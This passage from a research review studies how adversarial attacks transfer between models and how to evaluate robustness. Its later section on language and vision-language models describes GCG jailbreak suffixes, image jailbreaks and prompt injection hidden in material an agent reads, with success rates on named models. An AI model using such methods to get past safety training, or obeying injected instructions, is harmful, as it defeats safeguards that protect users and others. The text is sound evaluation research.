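Deployed models also prepare an image before classifying it. A typical ResNet-50 shrinks the image to 256 pixels across and crops the central 224. Li and colleagues attacked their models with I-FGSM images from ResNet-50, with and without this preparation. Preprocessing raised mean accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, which removed about an eighth of the attack's successes. Resizing may also favour smooth perturbations over fine ones, as it probably did for VGG-16 in the 2019 appendix. Readers could then mistake the effect of preprocessing for an advantage of the blur against a whole class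 of models.

Many experiments feed the target model an adversarial image with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files first. Rounding to whole values moves a pixel by at most half a shade, which is 3% of a 16-shade budget but 12.5% of a 4-shade budget. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, while JPG compression can remove fine patterns, so it may weaken an ordinary perturbation more than a blurred one.

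### How much 1,000 images can show

With 1,000 images and a success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{1000}}\approx 2.8\ \text{points}.$$

The uncertainty in the difference between two attacks tested on separate samples is about four points. Many differences reported in transfer papers are smaller. But researchers nearly always test both attacks on the same images, and a paired test takes this into account.

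Let $b$ be the number of images that only the baseline attack fools, and $c$ the number that only the new attack fools. Images on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. The estimated loss over $n$ images is $(b-c)/n$, with an approximate 95% interval of

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

Suppose the baseline attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 images and the new attack on 280. If only the baseline succeeds on $b=30$ images and only the new attack succeeds on $c=10$, an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.002. If $b=130$ and $c=110$, the p-value is about 0.2. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each image, not just a table of rates, to run this test.

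A claim that a technique causes no loss needs a slightly different test, because failing to find a loss doesn't show that there is none. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, such as two points, and accept the claim only if the whole interval lies below that limit. With $b=103$ and $c=98$, the estimated loss is half a point, but the interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3 points, which is too wide to accept the claim. With 5,000 images and the same proportions, it would run from −0.7 to 1.7 points, and the claim could be accepted.

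The 2019 appendix's white-box result for MI-FGSM on Inception v3 passes this test even without per-image results. The two versions of the attack failed on 22 and 21 images, so their outcomes differed on at most 43. The upper end of the interval for the loss in success rate is therefore about 1.2 points, though this covers only the 7×7 kernel.

The small number of targets is a second source of uncertainty, and testing more images doesn't reduce it. The blur's average change over the benchmark's seven normally trained targets is −3.2 points. If those models were a random sample of all such models, the 95% interval would run from −7.0 to 0.6. For the five defences, the average gain is 6.2 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 16.1. The models aren't a random sample, so these intervals are only a rough guide. Even so, the blur's effect on a typical undefended or defended model is much less certain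 than its effect on a single target such as Swin.

### A protocol for testing the claim

A researcher who wants to show that a transfer technique keeps the baseline attack's success could proceed as follows:

1. Name the surrogates, the targets in each group and the largest acceptable loss before running the test.
2. Choose the technique's settings on other images and other models, including some from each group. Then use one setting per surrogate for every target.
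3. Run the baseline and the new attack with the same surrogate weights, images, budget and steps. Add a version of the baseline with as many gradient computations as the new attack, and repeat everything at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.
4. Save the images as PNG files and give them to each target through its usual preprocessing.
5. Run every model on the clean images too. Count a success only where a correct answer becomes wrong, and publish the result for each image.
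6. Report the surrogate, the normally trained group and the defended group separately, with the largest drop on any single target.
7. Accept the claim for the surrogate or for the normally trained group only if the paired interval for its loss stays below the limit set in the first step.

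## What does a white-box result show that a transfer result does not?

A white-box result measures only the target, while a transfer result also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles it. Either result can prove that a model is weak, but not that it is strong. If an attack fools a model on 30% of images, at least that many have an adversarial example within the budget, but the other 70% may also have some that the attack did not find.

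Let $v$ be the share of images on which some permitted perturbation fools the target, counting only images that the target first got right. Let $S_a(i)$ be 1 if attack $a$ fools the target on image $i$ and 0 if not. Then for any attack $a$ in a set of attacks,

$$\frac1n\sum_i S_a(i)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_i\max_{a'} S_{a'}(i)\ \le\ v .$$

The middle term counts an image if at least one of the attacks works on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting this value because $v$ is usually too hard to compute.

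If a white-box attack fails after a thorough search, that is fairly good evidence that the target is robust on that image, whereas a transfer attack may fail only because the surrogate's gradient pointed the wrong way for this target. A white-box failure is weaker evidence when the search is less thorough. At a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to need up to 1,000 small steps to converge, but transfer papers often stop after ten.

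### The consistency check

Comparing the two kinds of attack on one target can expose a weak white-box search. The argument runs as follows:

1. Both attacks face the same target, with the same images, budget and definition of success.
2. An attacker who can read the target is free to ignore its gradients and build the image on a surrogate instead.
3. The best white-box attack therefore succeeds on every image where a transfer attack succeeds.
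4. On some image, the transfer attack succeeded and the white-box attack under test failed.

The white-box attack was therefore not the best one available, and its success rate understates $v$. The attack may have had too few steps, a bad step size or a bug. Or the target may mask its gradients, so that following them fails to find adversarial examples that exist nearby. The check doesn't distinguish these causes. Running the same attack on a similar model without the defence helps tell them apart, because an attack that also fails there is probably broken.

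Average success rates can hide cases where a white-box attack fails on an image but a transfer attack succeeds. Suppose a white-box attack fools a model on 300 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack fools it on 200. The white-box attack has the higher average, but if it failed on 50 of those 200 images, at least 350 images are vulnerable.

The check also works only when both success rates are measured on the same target model. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM images built on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled ResNet-50, but VGG-16 may just be easier to fool. It would be a warning sign if images built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 more often than images built on ResNet-50 did.

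### Two models that failed the check

The adversarially trained Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues examined is a clear example. The table gives its error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256, and those of a CIFAR-10 model from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) at about 8/255.

| Target | First white-box attack | Transfer attack | Better white-box attack |
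|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding | 20% | 33% | 70% |

The Inception model already misclassified 22% of clean images, so the first white-box attack raised the error rate by less than five percentage points, and the transfer attack raised it by about 14.

The better attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 was only slightly more complicated than the first. It spends half the budget on a random step and the other half on a single gradient step from the new position. It beat an attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps did better than the random start (86.3% against 80.0%). So for the adversarially trained model, a random first step worked better than a step along the gradient at the clean image.

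The gradient's average size was larger than in the ordinary model (0.17 against 0.10), so it hadn't vanished, but it pointed the wrong way. Tramèr and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which rewards a low loss on the images that a single-step attack produces. A model can achieve this by resisting every perturbation within the budget or, as this model largely did, by making the single-step attack produce harmless ones.

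Ensemble adversarial training removes much of this incentive. In the version with three fixed models, the error rate under single-step white-box attacks rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. The new model would have looked much worse judged by that figure alone, although it resisted transfer attacks better.

Thermometer encoding, the other defence in the table, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one level to the next, so it has no useful derivative. Its inventors designed a white-box attack for it. The defended model kept 80% accuracy under that attack, but only 67% on images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model.

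Athalye and colleagues then ran the model normally in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30%. An adversarially trained model without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had weakened the model, though it had seemed to protect it.

In both cases, the transfer attack exposed a problem but missed much of the vulnerability. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy with fair accuracy under transfer as a mixture of masking and real robustness. That fits the thermometer model, which kept some accuracy under the better attack.

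### How much does passing the check prove?

The idea behind the check is older than these cases. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) had found that images built on a substitute model could get past defences that hide useful gradients. Tramèr and colleagues then advised researchers to test every defence in both settings.

Athalye and colleagues made the comparison one of five warning signs of masking. The other four are:

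- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps
- an unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

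A weak transfer attack makes the check too easy to pass. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, such as the same model without its defence. They also suggest trying a strongly adversarially trained surrogate or several surrogates at once.

On the ensemble-trained Inception v3, for example, the single-step white-box attack flipped about 25% of the model's correct answers on clean images, while the strongest transfer attack tried by Tramèr and colleagues flipped about 12%. Dong and colleagues later built MI-FGSM images on six other models and fooled the same target on more than 40% of images. The image sets differ, but the gap is large enough that the single-step attack would probably have failed the check against MI-FGSM.

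A white-box attack can lower accuracy far more than its transferred version and still miss adversarial examples. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports 44.83% accuracy under a 40-step white-box PGD attack and 70.13% under the transferred version. AutoAttack, also with white-box access, lowered accuracy to 39.43%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images.

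A defence can also pass all five tests and still depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. Its inventors had reported none of the warning signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, the noise seemed to raise an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

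Failing the check proves that the white-box attack missed some adversarial examples. Passing it is much weaker evidence, because both attacks may have missed the same ones.

### Robust to transfer but easy to fool directly

A model that is robust to every white-box attack is also robust to transfer attacks, because an attacker with white-box access can use those too, but the converse doesn't hold. In 2018, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* argued that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, but accepted that ensemble adversarial training and the denoiser HGD had made real progress against attackers without access to the model.

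Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that ordinary training settings can shift a model's robustness to transfer attacks and to query attacks in opposite directions. Their transfer attack, CWA, used ten surrogate models trained with default settings. Their query attack, SquareAttack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 500 queries per image. Neither attacker had access to the target model's internals. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the targets discussed below are single ResNets.

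| Dataset and learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks but reduced robustness to query-based attacks. On ImageNet, it also reduced clean accuracy by 22 points while improving robustness to transfer attacks by nine.

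Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to smoothness. A low learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss curves more sharply around each image. The model's gradients then align less with those of smoother surrogates, and on CIFAR-10 the median alignment fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. But sharper curvature also means that a smaller change can fool the model, which helps an attacker who can test changes on it directly.

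A researcher who ran only the transfer attack would conclude that the CIFAR-10 model trained at the low learning rate has 48% robust accuracy. The query attack shows that its robust accuracy is at most about 13%. A strong white-box attack might lower that bound further, so these results don't show whether the lower learning rate improved worst-case robustness.

The gain under transfer may also depend on the attacker using default surrogates. Tramèr and colleagues define a transfer attacker as someone who knows the target's training procedure but not its weights. Such an attacker could train surrogates with the same low learning rate, which might restore some of the lost alignment.

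The conflict can be reduced. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for ones that kept clean accuracy high and did well against whichever attack was stronger. For a single CIFAR-10 model, the chosen settings gave 87% accuracy on clean images, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training did much better, with about 69% under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks. Its clean accuracy was only one point lower, but it needed far more computation. Djilani and colleagues likewise found that models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resist transfer better.

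### Who needs a transfer attack to keep its white-box success?

A transfer attack's white-box success rate is of little use to a defender who wants to know how robust a model is. The defender needs the strongest attack on that particular model, and Carlini and colleagues argue that even the best existing attacks aren't enough with default settings, and that the defender should adapt the attack to the defence. Such a defender would use neither MI-FGSM nor its translation-invariant version, so it doesn't matter whether the blur lowers MI-FGSM's success rate on its surrogate by two points or twelve.

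An attacker whose target model is hidden may not care about white-box strength, since fooling the surrogate has no value in itself. An attack that fools the surrogate on 90% of images and the target on 70% is more useful to this attacker than one that fools the surrogate on 100% and the target on 50%.

The exception is when the hidden target is the surrogate or contains it. This happened in the 2017 NIPS contest, where Tramèr and colleagues published their defended model after the first round and most of the top defences in the final round built on it. Contestants could therefore run a white-box attack on a component of many of their targets. But this didn't guarantee success. One defence, which randomly changed each image before passing it to the published model, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack.

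White-box success matters most to researchers who compare attacks, because it helps them work out why an attack transferred badly. If the attack also fails on its surrogate, as SVRE mostly did on ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark's targeted test, the problem arose before transfer. An attack that transfers badly despite a white-box rate close to 100% probably produces perturbations too specific to the surrogate.

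The white-box rate can also show that a model is a bad surrogate. Single-step images built on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were weak against other models too. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the images built on the ordinary Inception v3. Masked gradients weaken attacks that use the model as a surrogate as well as direct attacks on it.

A low white-box success rate can also mean that the surrogate is robust. Fooling the model on half the images would be a good result against the robust surrogate used by Djilani and colleagues, but against an ordinary ResNet-50 it would mean that the attack had failed on nearly half the images where it could have succeeded. Researchers should therefore run a dedicated white-box attack on each surrogate and report its success rate next to the transfer attack's.

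Researchers should also check that the transfer attack has finished optimising. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. Researchers should measure transfer again at the higher step count, since extra steps can reduce transfer.

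## Does the same pattern appear in language and vision-language models?

Only part of the pattern appears in language and vision-language models. Making one attack work on many requests usually lowers its success on the surrogate, by ten percentage points or more in the two best comparisons. Building the attack on several models at once lowers that success little or not at all. No study appears to have properly measured whether gains against heavily safety-trained models reduce success against lightly safety-trained ones.

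### What is an undefended chat model?

Most attacks on chat models are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The surrogate is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A defended model has had adversarial training or safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A transfer-tuned attack is optimised over several requests, several surrogates or both.

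This mapping fails for undefended models. A normally trained image classifier usually gives the right answer until someone attacks it, but a chat model without safety training may comply with harmful requests even without an attack. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. They also sent the requests with no attack. Zephyr 7B, which its developers had trained only to be more helpful, complied with 83% of the standard requests, so an attack can do little to increase compliance in such a model.

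Most chat models fall in between. Mistral 7B and OpenChat had no specific safety measures in their training but still refused about half of the same requests. The terms "lightly safety-trained" and "heavily safety-trained" therefore describe targets more accurately than "undefended" and "defended".

Counting successes is also harder than with images because there is no correct label to check, so researchers usually have another model judge each answer. Mazeika and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if it got the details wrong, so that an incompetent model wouldn't look safe. They also fixed the length of the answers after finding that length alone could change success rates by up to 30%. Other studies used other judges and lengths, so rates are comparable only within a study.

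### The cost on the surrogate

Mazeika and colleagues tested three versions of GCG, an automated attack that adds a nonsensical string of text, called a suffix, to a request. The first makes a separate suffix for each request, and the second makes one suffix for many requests. Both are white-box attacks on the model being tested. The third also makes one suffix for many requests, but it uses four surrogate models at once and targets the other models.

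These are some of the results on 200 self-contained requests (7B means seven billion parameters):

| Model | Role in the four-model attack | No attack | Separate suffixes | One suffix, one model | One suffix, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | surrogate | 0.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | surrogate | 0.5% | 28.0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | surrogate | 21.5% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
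| Vicuna 13B | surrogate | 13.5% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | target | 0.0% | 36.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | target | 7.0% | 79.5% | 73.3% | 48.4% |
| Orca 2 7B | target | 41.0% | 56.0% | 46.3% | 82.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | target | 83.0% | 90.5% | 82.7% | 78.6% |

Over the 19 models tested with all three versions, using one suffix for many requests lowered mean white-box success from 69.1% to 58.6%. Some loss is expected because no shared suffix can beat the best suffix for each request, just as no single attack can beat the best attack for each image. But a real search can miss the best suffixes, so a shared suffix sometimes has a higher measured success rate. The loss is easy to see on the Llama 2 models because attack success rates on them are far below 100%, unlike those on the image classifiers.

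Adding surrogates reduced success much less. Mean success across the four surrogates fell from 48.5% with a suffix built on each model alone to 46.3% with one built on all four. Success fell by 8.4 points on Vicuna 13B but rose by 4.3 points on Llama 2 13B.

On the same 19 models, the one-model suffixes averaged 58.6% and the four-model suffixes averaged 58.5%. The published average for the four-model suffixes is much lower, at 48.0%, because it includes ten more models, most of them commercial models that are hard to jailbreak.

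*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a comparison in which white-box performance fell while transfer improved. It used GCG for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. The surrogate was Qwen3-4B, and the injections were either made for a single task or universal.

| Model | Role | Single-task | Universal |
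|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | surrogate | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | target | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | target | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | targets | below 2% | below 2% |

The universal version of the attack succeeded about 14 percentage points less often on the surrogate and about 11 points more often on the larger Qwen model. The test used only 20 task pairs, chosen from cases where the attack had already worked on the surrogate, so success rates on the surrogate are higher than they would be on unselected tasks.

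In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, tuning for transfer doesn't always weaken the white-box attack. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to make these models answer harmful requests. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight. They needed about as many steps as images optimised on one model and reached the same final loss, so a ceiling on the success rate probably isn't hiding a weaker attack.

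However, neither the eight-model images nor images built on one model jailbroke any model outside the group. Using more surrogates didn't weaken the attack, but it didn't improve transfer either.

### Lightly and heavily safety-trained targets

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, come closest to testing whether gains on one group of targets reduce success on the other. They built GCG suffixes on different sets of surrogates, tested them on 13 open models, and measured success as the increase in harmful answers over the rate without a suffix. Six of the models were trained for safety with preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

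When the surrogates went from two Vicuna models to four models, by adding two called Guanaco, the increase in harmful answers changed as follows:

- On Vicuna-7B, a surrogate both times, it stayed at 66.7 points.
- On OpenChat, an unseen model without preference-based safety training, it rose from 1.3 to 9.3 points.
- On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, all trained with preference optimisation, it stayed at zero.

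Adding surrogates therefore did not lower success on any of these models. But each number comes from 25 requests and three suffixes, so the gain on OpenChat is only six more harmful answers out of 75. Because no attack worked on the heavily trained models, the experiment can't show how a gain against them would have affected success on the other models. A better test would increase one setting, such as the number of requests or surrogates, until success against heavily trained models rose, and report success on the surrogates and the lightly trained models at every step.

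In *HarmBench*, the four-model suffixes transferred to Llama 2 70B, a heavily trained model, and succeeded on 15.2% of requests, possibly because two of their surrogates were smaller Llama 2 models. This resembles the gain from robust surrogates in image classification. But Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat. Their suffixes were weak to begin with, adding an average of only four points on Llama2-13B-Chat even when built directly on it, so there was little success to transfer.

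The four-model suffixes also worked better on Orca 2 7B (82.4%) than separate suffixes built on Orca itself (56.0%). The white-box search on Orca therefore fails the consistency check used for image classifiers.

A low success rate for every version of GCG doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Mazeika and colleagues adversarially trained a model against GCG, and none of the three versions succeeded on more than 0.5% of the standard requests. But TAP, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 76.5%.

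It is also hard to tell which models count as heavily trained. Meade and colleagues put Starling in that group, and Starling-7B-β gave almost no harmful answers without an attack. In *HarmBench*, however, a Starling 7B model complied with 65% of the standard requests without an attack. The version and the requests probably differed, but a study that sorted models by name alone could put Starling in either group.

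Safety training isn't the only reason suffixes fail to transfer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) built universal suffixes that make a model answer in German, which no model is trained to refuse. The suffix built on Gemma-2-2B worked on that model for 90% of the 20 prompts used to make it, but for only 65% on Gemma-1.1-2B and 5% on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Other pairs did much better. A suffix built on Llama-3.2-3B worked for 95% of the prompts on both that model and Llama-3.2-1B.

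The attack's near-total failure on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the prompt-injection test could therefore be due to their safety training, their differences from Qwen, or both.

### Similar models

Similarity between surrogate and target seems to matter at least as much here as it does for image classifiers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models and measured, for each of the 380 ordered pairs, how well a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target. The prediction was better when the two models were more similar.

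This is compatible with the prompt-injection result, where the attack that was weaker on the surrogate transferred better, because the two studies compare different things. Among existing jailbreaks, the strong ones may work on many models, partly because some requests are easy to get past any model. Retuning one attack to cover more tasks can still make it weaker on its surrogate and stronger on other models.

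An attack doesn't always need to be strong on the surrogate to transfer, either. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four safety-trained models, 100 for every request. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others sent to the same model. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

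Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than the reverse. *AnchorRep* (2026), which tested GCG suffixes between 19 models, gives larger examples from models related to Mistral:

| Pair | From Hermes-2 | To Hermes-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-2 and Zephyr | 58% | 11% |
| Hermes-2 and NeuralChat | 75% | 13% |

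Reversing the direction of transfer changes the target as well as the surrogate, so these results don't establish that a model that is harder to jailbreak makes a better surrogate. Hermes-2 may just be harder to jailbreak than the other two. The comparison by Ball and colleagues has the same problem, because Qwen was also the easiest model to jailbreak with its own suffixes. A fair comparison of surrogates would keep the target fixed, as the image studies with ordinary and robust surrogates did.

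In vision-language models, even close relatives often weren't similar enough. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models one at a time, and every image jailbroke its own surrogate within 500 steps, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. None transferred to another model, even when the two shared a vision component or a language model. The researchers then tried near-copies of the surrogate, with Claude 3 Opus scoring how harmful and helpful the answers were:

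- When the target had the same starting weights and some extra training data, the score rose from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate.
- When the target was the surrogate itself after two more passes through the same training data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
- When the target had the same starting weights but two stages of training instead of one, the image didn't transfer at all.

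With eight near-copies as surrogates, the attack scored close to the maximum on most of the related targets but still failed on the one trained in two stages. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find broadly transferable image jailbreaks despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.
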